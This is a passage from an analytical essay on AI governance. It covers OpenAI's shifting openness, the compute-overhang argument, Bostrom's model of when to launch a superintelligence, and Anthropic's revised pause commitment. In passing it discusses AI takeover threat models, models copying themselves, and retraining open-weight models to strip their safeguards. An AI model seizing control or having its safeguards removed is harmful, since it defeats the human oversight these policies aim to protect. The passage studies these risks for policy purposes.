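The institute's own early publications contain much of the case against its present position. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered in 2001 that no such "we" existed. Like Drexler, he expected a partial ban to give the lead to those who ignored it, and he thought it would also drive the work out of public view. He argued that anyone who disagreed should first persuade the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

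He calculated that a policy with a 5% chance of avoiding a danger entirely, and a 90% risk of extinction otherwise, carries a total risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. Accepting a 20% risk is much safer, though people who flinch from every risk may prefer the first policy. The calculation is correct, and the disagreement is over how risky careful development would be. If careful developers could get the risk down to 20%, a long-shot campaign for a halt that crowded out their work would be a terrible mistake. But if careful development carries a 95% risk, the campaign is the better choice even with a 5% chance of success. The institute has moved from roughly the first estimate to roughly the second, while most of its critics have not.

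The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a different objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that people who try to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and that someone else will build the first powerful AI before they finish. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This answers Legg's point about speed but not his doubt about working without a concrete design. The institute later concluded that theoretical research had moved too slowly, which gives that doubt some support. People who share it can argue that a long halt would deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study.

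Other critics doubt that a superintelligence could overpower everyone. A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, commented that people are far more intelligent than the mosquito that carries malaria and would be glad to see it extinct, yet are not close to eradicating it. But people have unintentionally driven many other species to extinction by taking over their habitat, which weakens the comparison.

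The speed of AI's improvement matters more. Yudkowsky's early warnings assumed that an AI might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours, so its makers would have to get everything right on the first attempt. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident of such a jump, because its proponents had not yet addressed many arguments for a slower rise. If improvement is gradual, developers can find and correct bad aims in weak systems before building strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, because a weak system can't take control whatever its aims are, so the first system that can will be the first real test.

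## Publishing AI research and model weights openly

Yudkowsky's institute has come to fear that anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. In 2015, OpenAI's founders were more worried that a single company would own it, so they planned to share the technology with everyone. Within a month they had privately accepted an argument that sharing would eventually do harm. OpenAI became less open over the next decade and then partly reversed course.

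OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. The original wording, preserved in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), included the word "safely". OpenAI's website now omits it, and the shorter wording already appears in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post written six days after the launch.

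The post also quotes an interview in which the co-chairs explained why wide access would protect people. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Asked whether OpenAI's work might empower a villain, Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to contain an occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or a villain seized it.

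*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that OpenAI's founding rested on a version of the argument "it will be built anyway". In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do so first. His plans for openness allowed for withholding dangerous work. In June he expected a continuing discussion about what to open-source, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

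### The argument that changed the plan

The Slate Star Codex post imagines a race between Dr Good, who will test his AI until it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If they start at the same time, Dr Amoral wins, because testing takes time. The hope is that the best researchers will join Dr Good and give him a head start. If he publishes his designs, he loses that head start, because Dr Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while Dr Good is still testing.

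The blogger accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and were easy to control, because the main danger would then be that a few people owned it. If AI improved suddenly and were hard to control, openness would let the most careless developer set the pace. If openness does 10 units of good in the first case and 100 units of harm in the second, it is worth having only when the probability of the second case is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

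That threshold depends on how bad a monopoly would be. The blogger thought even a company that took over the world would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, and he expected governments to restrain a company long before that. But a permanent tyranny could destroy most of the future's potential value. If preventing one is worth 100 units instead of 10, openness is the better choice until the probability of the second case reaches 50%.

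On 2 January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk the post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting researchers for the time being, and Musk answered "Yup".

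This was 22 days after the launch. The founders had no new evidence and no product to protect, so the new argument is the best explanation for the change. But the email also shows openness had been useful to them. Three days before the launch, Musk had written that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

### Why a leader needs a margin

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (technical report 2016, journal article 2017) gave a more thorough analysis. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought this was good in the near term, because any number of people can use an idea or a program without using it up. Requiring every company to publish might weaken the incentive to invest in research, but a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress.

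For the long term, he considered two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by bringing advanced AI sooner, making the race to build it closer, or involving more outsiders.

Bostrom gave little weight to the first effect, the earlier arrival of superintelligence, because a bit more openness would hardly change the date. Whether earlier arrival is good also depends on one's values. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today may want superintelligence quickly, in the hope that it will save some of them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about whether humanity survives the transition, and earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare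 for it.

The tighter race was a more serious concern. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined a control method that needed six months of work after the rest of the AI was ready. A developer with a nine-month lead could do that work and still finish first. If openness cut the lead to four months, a rival could launch an unsafe system two months before the leader finished. A developer with no lead would also fall behind if it used a safety method that made its AI less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

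Openness would also bring more developers close to the frontier of AI capabilities, and one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers (1 − 0.9³) and 88% with twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep each of them in check. Developers who started from the same published code might build systems with the same flaw, and these could all fail together. Even a variety of AIs might not protect people. Modern humans competed with one another for thousands of years, and this did little to protect other human species. Coordination would also be harder in a world with many independent powers if a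 future weapon favoured attack over defence.

The best argument for openness was that outsiders could improve safety. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its performance, because they get more objective feedback on performance. Outside experts could correct that bias, and those with no stake in the project might be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone. Bostrom's conclusions were tentative, but he considered it an important harm that the leader would lose the freedom to slow down. He also thought the political effects of a closer race were probably bad, on balance, for reducing existential risk.

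### What to publish

Publishing research and model weights still spreads benefits and lets more people scrutinize the work, but it has a harmful side effect that may outweigh these advantages. It therefore makes sense to look for things a developer can share without that side effect.

Bostrom considered openness about safety methods clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. He thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects, since it would help governments and the public to prepare, but news that a breakthrough was close might intensify the race.

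Whether openness about science and source code does good or harm could depend on its timing. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will probably have spread by the time it matters, so early openness does little harm. A developer could therefore publish openly at first and stop later, as Sutskever proposed. Bostrom pointed out that a developer that keeps the option of closing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, which undermines one of the main reasons for openness, the hope of preventing a monopoly.

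Bostrom didn't consider model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, separately. Publishing methods mainly helps well-funded rivals catch up, because anyone who uses the methods must still pay for training, which only a few organisations can afford for the largest models. Publishing weights mainly lets more people use the model, including those who would misuse it, because running and modifying a finished model costs a small fraction of what training it does.

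These distinctions didn't produce agreement. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared letting a few developers decide the values of a general AI.

### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI made its change of mind public in its 2018 Charter. It was publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also worried that the last stage of developing general AI might become a race without time for precautions. If a careful project came close to building general AI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and help it.

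By then the company also needed much more money. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and decided late that year to create a for-profit entity. Sutskever had accepted the argument for closing a year before OpenAI recognised how much money it needed, so that need can't explain where the argument came from, though it may have made the company more willing to act on the argument.

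The first important test was GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that it would withhold the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

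OpenAI cited the Charter, but its argument differed from the one Sutskever had accepted in 2016. The danger was ordinary misuse of GPT-2, a fairly weak system that nobody thought could escape human control. Researchers could look for evidence of that misuse, which they couldn't do for a race to superintelligence that hadn't happened yet.

To gather that evidence, the company adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. The first had about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and a version half the full size followed in August. Four research organisations got access to the unreleased full model to study how people might misuse it and how to detect its output.

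In August OpenAI reported some worrying results. In an experiment by researchers at Cornell, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. Automatic detectors were right at most about 95% of the time, and OpenAI thought a useful one might need at least 99.9%. If 1% of a million articles are synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds flags 9,500 synthetic articles and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged articles are genuine.

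OpenAI released the full model anyway on 5 November 2019. Synced (2019) listed the company's findings, including that people could adapt the model for misuse, that detection was difficult, and that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The last finding offered limited reassurance, because the public had never had the full model. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat, and that determined people could build such models without its help.

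By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two recent master's graduates recreated it before the full release, according to a *Wired* story in beSpacific's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020).

As with nanotechnology, withholding a model prevents less harm the more likely it is that someone else will release a similar one. But the benefits of releasing it shrink in the same proportion, because people can also put the copy to good uses. Replication of GPT-2 therefore made the decision about releasing it less important without changing whether release was good or bad on balance. The evidence in favour of releasing GPT-2 was the lack of visible misuse, which may not hold for stronger models.

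### Selling access

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an application programming interface (API). Customers send text to the company's computers and receive the model's output, but never get the weights. The first of OpenAI's three main reasons for this choice was that selling the technology would help pay for its research. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI also stressed that it could change or restrict access through an API if harmful uses appeared, but couldn't do so after releasing an open model.

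The safety reason is a good one even if it was convenient. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being harmful. Over ten years, publishing the weights brings 10 units of benefit a year if the model is harmless and 40 units of harm a year if it isn't, for an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. An API reaches fewer people and brings 7 units of benefit a year if the model is harmless, but the company can shut it down after one year if the model is harmful. Its expected value is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 40 = 59, so publishing the weights is worse than offering an API even though its expected value is positive.

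This decision still does not show how much safety mattered, because a company that wants to charge for a model has a reason not to give it away. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The Fletcher School puts Microsoft's initial investment at $1 billion and the total by 2024 at more than $13 billion. The decision to withhold GPT-2 is better evidence of sincere concern about misuse, because OpenAI had no product to protect then, though it was already planning to raise money commercially.

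The company also changed what it meant by openness. In 2015 Altman said that its AI would be open source and usable by everyone. In March 2024, responding to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI said that its mission had never implied open-sourcing general AI, and cited its free service as a way of spreading the benefits. Free access doesn't let people inspect or modify the AI, or keep it running if the company withdraws it. It therefore spreads some of the benefits but leaves control with one company, which was the danger the founders had set out to avoid.

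OpenAI quoted Sutskever's 2016 email as evidence but left the words about recruitment out of its main text. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted them and concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That is probably too strong, because Altman had told Musk in June 2015, before they had a team or had made a public announcement, that a future in which many people held AI seemed the safest.

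### The return to open weights

OpenAI's position shifted again after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model with open weights in January 2025. Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weights models, called gpt-oss, but kept the weights of its most capable systems private.

This change followed a shift in the market more than any new argument about safety. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from models to the applications and systems that organisations build around them. An open model would also let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use its own services, such as a bank that wouldn't let customer data leave its computers. The release was compatible with the 2016 plan, because a company can publish a model that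 rivals have already matched without giving up much of its lead.

Supporters argue that open weights keep a few companies from controlling the market and make independent research possible. Outsiders with the weights can examine a model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has replaced the model. Researchers can also study a model without a public release, as in the GPT-2 partnerships, but the company then chooses who gets to examine it.

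DeepSeek's success strengthened the argument that American companies should publish their weights, because developers elsewhere may otherwise build on Chinese models and come to depend on them. But an American company that released its best model to win users abroad would also give it to Chinese laboratories, reducing the lead that might have allowed the company to slow down for safety.

Opponents of open release point out that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies. The first objection matters little for a model that is harmless without safeguards, but it becomes more serious as models grow more capable. Before release, a developer can retrain the model as a hostile user would and measure what it can then do. But this test covers only the methods the developer's staff think of, and users can keep inventing others as long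 as copies exist.

The lag between closed and open models gives people time to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access need eight months to repair them. They finish in time if an equally capable open model appears after twelve months, but if it appears after four, attackers have four months to exploit the remaining flaws. The same open release can therefore do serious damage before the repairs and be harmless after them. A company that withholds its weights gives defenders this time only if no other developer publishes an equivalent model first.

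## Slowing AI while computer hardware keeps improving

Keeping a model's weights private may give defenders a few months to prepare. Slowing AI development could give everyone years, but whether that helps depends on which part of the work slows down. In 2014 Bostrom wanted computer hardware to improve more slowly and AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would, because he worried that people would have too little time to prepare and that developers with abundant computing power wouldn't need to understand what they were building.

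The worry that developers would build AI systems without understanding them has proved fairly accurate. Developers have made much of their progress by training larger models on more chips, and they can't fully explain how the resulting systems work.

According to the overhang argument, pausing the training of large AI models is bad even if more time is good. Chips keep improving during the pause, so computing power accumulates, and developers can use it all at once when training resumes. AI then improves in a jump, and nobody gets to study the intermediate systems or adapt to them. The argument doesn't apply to slowing hardware, which would leave less computing power to accumulate. Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom about hardware and still oppose a pause in training.

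The stock of chips also matters after training, because the same chips can run the finished model. Suppose a superintelligent program needs 10,000 chips to run. Ten copies can run at once if the world has 100,000 suitable chips when someone creates it, and a thousand copies can run if the world has ten million.

### How much a pause stores up

Some rough growth rates, close to recent trends, show how large the jump might be. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of the largest chip clusters grows about 2.5-fold a year, because companies also buy more chips. The computation used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, partly because developers also train for longer.

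Suppose every developer stops large training runs for two years. If only price-performance improves, the same budget then buys about twice as much computation (1.4²). Training runs normally grow that much in five months. If clusters also keep growing, the available computation increases about 6 times (2.5²), which is normally a little under 14 months of growth in training runs.

Without the pause, the largest runs would have grown 25-fold in those two years. So even if developers use everything they have stored on the first day after the pause, they are still behind where they would have been, by about 19 months in the first case and 10 in the second. The pause delays AI, but the jump makes the delay shorter than the pause itself.

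Better algorithms could make the jump larger. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given result each year, including during the pause, the factor of 6 becomes about 25. But normal progress is also faster, at a factor of 10 a year instead of 5, so the jump equals about 17 months of normal progress.

Whether the pause does good or harm depends on how useful the lost time would have been. Let *w* be the value of a year of safety work on the systems that exist before the jump, and *s* the value of a year of work on the stronger systems that the jump skips. With growing clusters, a two-year pause adds 2*w* and loses about 1.14*s*, so it does good only if *s* is less than about 1.75 times *w*. If only price-performance improves, the limit is about 4.8 times *w*. If hardware grows by a factor *h* each year and training runs by a factor *g*, the limit is ln *g* / ln *h* times *w*, regardless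 of how long the pause lasts.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that developers make the whole jump in a day. In practice they would need time to find faults in much larger training runs. But the calculation also shows that the overhang argument could succeed if work on weak systems teaches researchers almost nothing about strong ones. In that case *w* is close to zero, and the pause does harm even if the overhang is small.

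### Altman's case for building AI soon

Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, cited the overhang in February 2023 to argue that an early arrival of general AI might be safer. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for general AI to arrive early rather than late, and then improve slowly rather than quickly. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier and to leave "less of a compute overhang", and slow improvement would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

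In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where the passage comes from, Altman also wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models.

Some of the forum's readers found the overhang claim confusing. One objected that if general AI came very soon, developers would not yet have scaled up training as far as they could, so the unused capacity would be large. Another suggested that Altman was thinking of a delay, after which a small cluster or even a laptop might be enough. The exchange led to a useful distinction between working on AI for ten years until it succeeds, and stopping for ten years and then building it almost at once. Unused computing power accumulates only if work stops, because continuous work uses new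 chips as they arrive. Altman's argument therefore counts against stopping and restarting, but not against AI arriving late after continuous work.

One reader raised the separate issue of coordination. The reader was willing to believe that AI arriving early could help, but argued that it would do so only if companies used the opportunity well, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought AI closer while intensifying the race.

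Altman later sought investment in chip manufacturing, which is hard to reconcile with his worry about an overhang. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* makes this criticism at length. A commenter on the earlier post took the fundraising as a sign that Altman had used the overhang argument to rationalise what he already wanted to do.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a reader separated three ways to speed up AI: more spending, better algorithms, and cheaper computation, which he considered more or less inevitable. A company that already spends nearly all it can has little room for a sudden increase, so heavy spending today could make later progress smoother. This defence justifies buying the chips that factories would make anyway, but not building new factories, which add to the world's supply. Every additional chip is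 available to whoever builds a superintelligence first. The argument could still be right even if Altman has motives for making it.

### Doubts about the overhang

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She had no firm view on whether anyone should try, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably". One objection she had heard was that fast progress might be smoother, and that smoothness might matter more than the total time available. Another was that safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close to that point as they can and then stop.

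She also suspected that people reasoning about AI tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, and so assume that a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever. It would be a similar mistake to treat the overhang as unlimited. At the growth rates above, it cancels between a fifth and three-fifths of the pause. Someone who thinks the overhang makes a pause harmful therefore has to argue that the time lost is much more valuable than the time gained.

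AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, examined whether other technologies had shown an overhang and concluded that they had not. A reader replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. Progress in AI may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models. If so, the record of other technologies is weak evidence about AI.

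Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument for a different reason. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they describe the hope behind it, which is that no single breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of the most capable AIs if those AIs always need a large share of the world's computers. They call this "a pretty bad argument" and think racing ahead would be suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to give a superintelligence good aims. If the problem needs decades of work, an extra year with strong systems won't solve it, and it hardly matters how smooth progress is.

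### Choosing what to pause

Computing power builds up during a pause in training only if chip production continues. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes regulating the production and sale of chips. A government that limited both chips and training would reduce *h* and therefore the overhang. This would also follow Bostrom's advice from 2014. But chips have many other uses, so limiting them would burden everyone else more than a rule about a few very large training runs would.

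Governments could also limit how fast training runs grow after the pause. If the limit were a factor of 5 per year, developers would use the accumulated computing power gradually and there would be no sudden jump. But the more computing power had accumulated, the more a developer could gain by breaking the limit.

Very long pauses are harder to enforce. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.4 times a year, it will be about 840 times greater after 20 years, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.2 million. A pause that stops only training, while hardware keeps improving, could therefore lead to the outcome Yudkowsky predicted in 2001, in which AI is built by people whom no treaty could control, even if every large company follows the rules.

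### When to launch a superintelligence

The overhang argument leaves out another harm of any delay, which is that people die while they wait. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked what timing would be best for the people alive today. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumed that people have on average 40 years left to live. If the launch of a superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives more expected years of life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability of failure. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would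 fall to 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the paper's basic timing model, the risk of failure falls by a constant proportion each year. The best time to launch is when this risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls.

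If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait 9.4 years. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the threshold is about 3%, and they reach it in 3.9 years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. The starting risk is already below that, so they should launch at once and accept a 50% chance that everyone dies, because too many people would die during the wait to justify the small gain in safety.

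These answers change considerably with the assumptions. The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
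| Life after success is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Additional years of life matter less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Counting later years less makes people more cautious, because most of the 1,400 years are far off while the risk of dying in the launch is near. But if life after success would be much better, the same impatience favours an earlier launch, because people also want the better life sooner.

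People would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if ageing could be treated without it. In one version of the model, with a starting risk of 80%, such a treatment lengthens the best delay from 6.3 years to 18. The old and the sick also have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

Counting only people now alive has a particularly large effect on how long waiting is worthwhile. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighed the risk from superintelligence against other threats to humanity. Suppose those threats carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, and safety work cuts the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 2%, because another year then lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom's threshold for the same rate of safety progress is about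 19%, because an individual's yearly risk of death is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't reverse Bostrom's 2014 view, because he uses a different standard in it. He judges AI by the interests of people already alive, whereas in the 2014 talk he judged it by its effect on the long-term future. In a note that opens the paper's online version, he warned that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include other factors.

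Critics worry that readers will ignore the warning. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote it to argue for speed, even though it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. Another commenter, apparently Bostrom, replied that he would not endorse the paper's standard all things considered, but defended studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time.

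### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom advised developers to move quickly until they can build general AI, then pause before fully deploying it, an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He favors this timing because he expects researchers to learn much more once they have the actual system to test. In the terms used earlier, *s* is much larger than *w*, so a pause is worth more if it comes late.

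In one of Bostrom's scenarios, general AI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy in the model is to skip as much of the five-year wait as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. If it starts at 80%, the best policy is to wait the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

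The case for speed also depends on whether the pause happens. The next table applies this scenario's rates to a starting risk of 50%, using Bostrom's simplest measure, expected years of life.

| Course of action | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Build it now, pause 1.3 years | 26% | 1,002 |
| Build it in five years, pause 1.3 years | 20% | 960 |
| Build it in five years, no pause | 39% | 762 |
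| Build it now, no pause | 50% | 700 |

Speeding up AI adds about 42 years to the average life if developers later pause, but takes away about 62 if they don't. Someone who speeds up AI expecting that pause is therefore betting that companies and governments will hold back when they have a very valuable system ready to use.

Bostrom's model doesn't include the overhang, but he lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. He also says that a premature pause could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. Many of these problems are less likely if the leading developer instead uses its lead to take more precautions. But Bostrom put the current lead at only a few months, and the pause in his example lasts almost sixteen months.

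## A promise by one company to pause on its own

A developer that leads by a few months would lose its lead if it paused for sixteen months and its rivals didn't. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause anyway if its safeguards weren't ready. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, partly because it had come to think that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing alone.

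### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level had its own safeguards against theft and harmful use of the model.

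Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or do both if it became able to build stronger models before it could put the matching safeguards in place. It planned to test a model each time the effective computation used to train it grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the protections weren't ready, training would stop until they were, unless closer study showed that the test had been too cautious. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

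The policy did allow for an extreme emergency. If, for example, a rogue state's reckless AI development made a global catastrophe imminent, and AI could help prevent it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition would not justify doing so. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The board could amend the policy, so the promise was revocable, but Anthropic did advertise it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

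### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry include the more demanding safeguards, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

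Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to pause if a less careful rival is close behind, which is when it would lose most by pausing.

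Public goals and regular risk reports partly replace the old promise. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must approve the report. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not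 possible".

Those are reasons to think that the promise was impractical or would achieve little, but the policy itself includes an argument that a pause could do more harm than good. If one developer paused to work on safety while others carried on without strong precautions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

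Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the old requirements in that time could mean pausing for years. By his account, the promise was already making it harder to assess risk honestly, because finding that a model had reached a threshold would have had such serious consequences that there was enormous pressure to conclude it hadn't.

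### When a lone pause increases the risk

Suppose two firms are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The careful firm has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and its rival has a 30% risk. The total risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. If the careful firm pauses alone and its chance of being first falls to 10%, the total risk rises to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. If both firms pause, remain equally likely to be first, and the extra time halves both risks, the total falls to 10%.

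Let *q* be the probability that the rival follows the careful firm's pause. The expected risk after the pause is 0.10*q* + 0.28(1 − *q*), which is below the original 20% only when *q* exceeds 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The same pause therefore lowers expected risk when the rival is likely to follow and raises it when the rival isn't.

Like the earlier argument that responsible people should build nanotechnology before others do, this argument depends on one developer actually being more careful than another. If the rival's risk is 12% instead of 30%, a lone pause raises the total risk only from 11% to 11.8%, and the necessary *q* falls to about 0.13. If the two firms are equally dangerous, a lone pause doesn't increase the risk.

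The length of the pause matters too. In the example, the careful firm loses most of its chance of winning and gains nothing from the extra time. A short delay might only reduce its chance of being first from 50% to 48%, and let it cut its own risk from 10% to 8%. The total risk is then 0.48 × 8% + 0.52 × 30%, or about 19.4%. This is slightly below the 20% risk without a pause, so a short delay can be worthwhile even if the rival never follows. The reversal therefore applies to pauses long enough for the careful firm to lose its position.

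A firm can also offer to pause only if its rival does. If the rival accepts with probability *q*, the expected risk is 0.10*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*), which is never higher than the original 20%. This makes conditional promises, such as those in version 3.0, attractive. But a rival may take a costly pause more seriously than an offer. If the offer has a 10% chance of being accepted, the expected risk falls to 19%, and an unconditional pause does better only if it has more than a 50% chance of persuading the rival.

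### The case against Anthropic's change of mind

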